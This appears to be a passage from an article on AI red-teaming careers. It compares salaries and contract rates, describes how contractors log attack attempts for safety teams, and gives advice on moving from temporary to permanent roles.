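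Anthropic's minimum pay of $320,000 for a safeguards red teamer is about $160 an hour over a 2,000-hour year, more than three times Claru's top rate. Contractors aren't necessarily beginners. Mindrift requires a degree and hands-on penetration testing experience for its *Freelance AI Red Team Engineer* job, which is flexible and part-time.

Claru's testers record every attempt, including failures, in a structured log, and a safety team uses the results to decide what to repair first. The log has enough data to calculate an attack success rate, but a contractor may not be allowed to show the log to anyone else. The work also gives testers little opportunity to choose a question, see a repair through or mentor a colleague, all of which employers reward in senior staff.

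Gray Swan has hired some Arena participants full-time, so temporary work can lead to a permanent job. How often this happens across the industry is unknown. A contractor who wants a permanent job would be wise to spend some time on work they can show, such as a disclosed flaw in another product or an open-source testing tool.
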